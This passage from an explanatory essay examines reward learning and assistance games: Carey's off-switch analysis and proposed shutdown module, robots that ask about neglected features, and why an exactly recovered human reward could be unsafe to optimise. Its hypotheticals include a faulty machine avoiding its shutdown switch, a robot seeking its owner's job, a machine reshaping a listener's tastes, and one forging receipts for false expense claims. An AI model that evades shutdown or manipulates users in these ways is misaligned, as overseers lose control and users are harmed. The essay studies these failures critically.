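- If the machine has to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, a faulty one does so, and the average is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly.
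- Compensating the machine for what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs it something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain.

One possible reply is that the machine should also doubt its reward model. If it puts the chance of a sign error at 1 per cent and reward 1 at 95 per cent, waiting for a human who never errs yields 0.5 more expected reward than acting immediately. But the advantage disappears if the human decides wrongly more than about 0.8 per cent of the time. The programmers also had to anticipate the sign error. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations that could also contain errors.

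Checking the machine's predictions doesn't solve the problem either. Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a machine should follow human orders for a while, and keep following them if its model predicts them badly. In Carey's counterexample, the machine's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts the human's orders perfectly and then carries out the bad action every time.

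Carey doesn't reject the framework of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had left misspecification to future work. He proposes adding a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system. The machine would have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) later cited his result as a reason to study corrigibility, the property of cooperating with correction. Carey's module would give a weaker guarantee than a bound on regret, but far less of the system would have to be right for the guarantee to hold.

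### Robots that ask about what they may have misunderstood

An off switch lets people stop a machine, but they may not know what it has misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that looks for gaps in the demonstrations it is given and asks about them. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The distances might vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on the cup.

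The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or didn't try to control that feature. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which features they seem to have neglected, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

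Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before giving extra demonstrations, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, watched it perform the task, or got no guidance.

| What people received | Average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| A demonstration by the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
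| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |

Naming the feature produced significantly better rewards, though the gain was only about 2 per cent of the range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. The gain depended on the robot giving extra weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant.

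The experimenters always named the neglected feature correctly, so the study tested whether people can use a correct explanation. They also told participants that all four features mattered, so participants didn't have to decide whether they cared about the laptop. The detection method relies on neglected features varying more than others. It would probably not prompt a question about the commuter's route, because she takes the long one so consistently.

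## Whether a correctly recovered human reward would be safe to optimise

Suppose a learner had the right behavioural model and data, and recovered exactly the reward function that drives a person's choices. A machine that optimised this function could still do things that the person, or everyone else, would object to.

### Wanting coffee and fetching coffee

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Much of human reward similarly concerns the person who receives it, including her hunger, comfort and status. A robot has little use for coffee, but it could use its owner's money or job. If she gets a reward of 10 from being head of her department, a robot with her reward function would get 10 from holding the post itself, so it would try to get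 the job.

Behaviour can't show which version is right. In every observation, the person who acts is also the person who drinks the coffee, so a reward for "whoever is acting drinks coffee" fits as well as a reward for "the owner drinks coffee". The designers therefore have to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, which is the basis of the assistance game. They call the flaw easily fixed, which is true in the coffee example.

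The fix is less complete for rewards that involve other people. Suppose a colleague also wants to be head of department. A machine that serves only the owner would help her undermine him, unless her own reward function gives enough weight to his interests. A machine that serves both has to weigh their interests against each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often applied to this problem. By this theorem, if the people and the machine all maximise expected utility, and the machine respects every preference that the people share, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

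The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and neither does behaviour, since a learner that doesn't know β can't tell how strongly each person wants the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any comparison between people needs a further moral justification. Google DeepMind (2020), summarising work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, says more generally that technical work alone can't settle which values to choose.

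### Installing only the good drives

Some researchers want machines to adopt part of the human reward function. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that if we could infer human reward functions, we could screen them, build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. It also describes a similar proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, then edit and install them in AI systems.

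The roadmap illustrates the benefit with a well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. Suppose making a paperclip subtracts 0.1 from the machine's reward. If every paperclip adds 1, the machine never stops. Many human drives weaken as they are satisfied, and a machine with such a drive might value each paperclip half as much as the one before. It would stop after four, because the fifth would add only 0.0625, less than the 0.1 subtracted for making it. It could still do something terrible to get the first four, so the roadmap also mentions a drive to avoid causing suffering and a drive to explore cautiously.

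To remove a drive, engineers first have to separate it from the others. This is hard, as in the example of the mouse's nest, where behaviour revealed only the combined value of warmth and food. One drive can also restrain another. Suppose a person would gain 3 by hiding a mistake at work but expects to lose 4 through her colleagues' disapproval, so she admits it. If engineers delete the desire for approval from the recovered reward because it leads to sycophancy, the expected loss of 4 disappears, and a machine optimising what remains hides its mistakes.

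The drives most important to the proposal may also be the hardest to infer from behaviour. The post *Reward Function Design* argues that human drives related to morality, norm-following and self-image depend on what is happening inside the brain as well as on what the person does. For example, someone can feel ashamed of a plan they never carried out. A reward function that covers only observable states and actions cannot represent that shame.

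The roadmap also cautions that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones, because agents with the same drives may end up competing for the same things. It suggests that AI systems should have a complementary role instead. So even a perfect inventory of human drives would not settle which of them a machine should have, and whoever does the screening would need a standard for deciding.

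### A packet of crisps

People's choices can also conflict with what they think is good for them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives the example of food, which never fully stops being rewarding because the body can store fat for later. Some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on this combined with the wide availability of extremely tasty food.

Suppose a woman eats a packet of crisps on 88 per cent of the evenings when there is one on the table. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, eating them is worth 2 more to her than leaving them, and we can suppose that this is exactly the reward that drives her choice. She also wishes she ate fewer crisps. Thinking it over calmly, she would put the value of each packet at −1. Her household robot has three options:

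| What the robot does | Reward per evening, by her cravings | Reward per evening, by her considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Buys no crisps | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves a packet on the table | 1.76 | −0.88 |
| Offers her an open packet until she eats it | 2 | −1 |

A robot that optimises the recovered reward chooses the last option every evening. The distinction between adopting and serving doesn't help, because the robot already acts entirely for her benefit, as measured by the recovered reward.

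A defender of IRL could say that the inference failed, because the craving is a mistake and a successful learner would have recovered the −1. That may well be right, but we can't say whether the inference succeeded until we have decided which of her choices count as mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't decide this from behaviour alone.

Observing more behaviour doesn't necessarily show the learner what she values. Every Sunday, for example, she locks the week's crisps in a box with a timer, which conflicts with the choices she makes when a packet is open. The learner can't resolve this conflict by counting choices. She faces an open packet far more often than she locks the box, but that doesn't make the craving a better guide to what she values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, some more immediate and others more long-term, and says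 it is unclear which layer should have authority. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, raises a similar question about human reward functions, asking which of the many ways people value things an AI should learn.

The defenders' better reply is that behaviour is only one kind of evidence about values, and a machine should also consider what people say. Suppose the learner thinks the woman is equally likely to endorse her snacking or to regret it. Both possibilities predict the same snacking, so watching her leaves the odds even. Then she says she wishes she could stop. If people who regret a habit say this 60 per cent of the time, and people who are happy with it say it 10 per cent of the time (perhaps to please a doctor), her remark makes regret six times as likely as endorsement.

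The 60 and the 10 are assumptions about how honestly people talk, like the one a machine would need in order to believe Nina's remark about the bishop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another assumption, that decisions people made after longer thought should get more weight, which would favour the locked box over the open packet.

### Machines that change what people want

Asking people what they want works less well when the machine can influence the answer. Suppose a machine chooses someone's music for 100 days. Jazz is worth 5 a day to her, and advertising jingles are worth 1. But if she hears only jingles for 10 days, her taste changes, and jingles are worth 8 a day to her from then on.

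| What the machine plays | Total, by her tastes at the time | Total, by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 500 | 500 |
| Jingles | 730 | 100 |

A machine that maximises her satisfaction as she goes along will play jingles, and by day 11 she will sincerely say she is delighted. *Constructive Alignment* objects that defining alignment as only satisfying the preferences people express doesn't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that shapes what they want.

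The machine could instead stick to the reward function it recovered on the first day. It would then have no reason to replace her tastes, but it would also go on playing jazz after she had discovered opera by herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a machine would need to distinguish legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and that it isn't obvious how to do so. They allow that some changes are easy to handle. When people change their minds because they have learned a relevant fact, a machine can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But someone who has come to love jingles is neither better nor worse informed than she was before.

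### Options that nobody has had

A person's reward function reflects the choices that person can make. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human can make two items of office supplies, while a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human's choices imply that a paperclip is worth 0.7 and a staple 0.3. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, worth 63, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. But if the human has no use for more than 60 paperclips, the 90 are worth only 42. The human's choices could not have revealed this limit, because the human never makes more than two items.

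This is another case of a reward that fails to transfer to a new situation, and the robot can solve it by asking the human, who knows how many paperclips she needs. The problem is harder when the person has no answer to give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences as needed from their reasons and values, rather than holding a complete set in advance, and that sometimes those reasons don't settle the choice. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

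Many people who can't decide between the two countries would still be undecided if the flat in the second were slightly larger. They therefore don't value the countries equally, because if they did, the larger flat would decide the matter. No pair of numbers can describe that attitude, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A learner that must use numbers could give the countries nearly equal values, and a machine optimising the result might then move the family abroad for a slightly larger flat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the machine help people make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best.

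Advanced AI could also create situations that people's existing concepts don't fit. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that developers train to get users' consent, when consent simply means explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes good at building emotional rapport, and users start to approve things they would otherwise have refused. Nobody had needed to ask whether this counts as consent when the developers trained the assistant. Spizzirri argues that collecting new preference data doesn't solve the problem, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, because people can learn to draw new distinctions, as Spizzirri does in this example. The problem is therefore a reason to keep asking people about their preferences as circumstances change.

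The learner may also lack concepts that people have. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) adds concepts to the standard IRL framework and reports, from theory and experiments, that value alignment may often be impossible when the learner and the human don't share the same concepts.

### From what people do to what machines should do

These examples reflect Hume's point about is and ought, that we can't derive what a machine ought to do from a description of what people do alone. Spizzirri says that IRL and assistance games both treat facts about behaviour as norms. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) rejects the obvious way to justify this step, which is to add a premise that machines ought to have our values, because research shows that most people cheat a little, and machines that imitated them would cause harm.

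A machine that optimises a person's reward could do more harm than the person's own cheating suggests. Suppose an employee could gain 5 by filing a false expense claim but would lose 100 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the claim is worth −5 on average, so she stays honest. A machine that forges receipts well enough to reduce the chance to 1 per cent would make the same claim worth 4. If it optimises her reward function, it will file false claims for her, even though she has never filed one.

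*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that if developers left dishonest behaviour out of the data, the machine's norms would come from the developers' own principles, not from observed human values. The paper favours stating and justifying those principles openly.

Another reply is to assume a moral framework, such as the utility function in an assistance game, and use behaviour only to fill in the details. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the problem to the assumed framework, which is itself a moral commitment, and a false one if some values can't be measured on a common scale.

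The is-ought argument shows that we can't derive a moral premise from behaviour alone, but behaviour can still be useful once we have one. Watching patients can't prove that doctors ought to relieve pain, but doctors who accept that they should can learn from watching patients which drugs work. Similarly, if we accept that machines should help people get what they would endorse on reflection, behaviour is relevant evidence about what that is. The is-ought argument is therefore a strong objection to optimising whatever reward best explains behaviour, but a much weaker one to using behaviour as evidence.

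The critics also accept reward learning for limited purposes. Spizzirri thinks a fixed objective is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to learned rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off cost, quality and time. A model of route preferences like the one in Google Maps is one example.

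Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead training a general assistant to meet a standard of good assistance that everyone affected has negotiated. The assistant would treat people's preferences as information it needs to do the job. It would respect the woman's wish to eat fewer crisps, and it might refuse to file the false expense claim. But this standard isn't a reward function that IRL could recover from her behaviour, and nobody can prove a bound on the assistant's regret until someone has expressed the standard in numbers.
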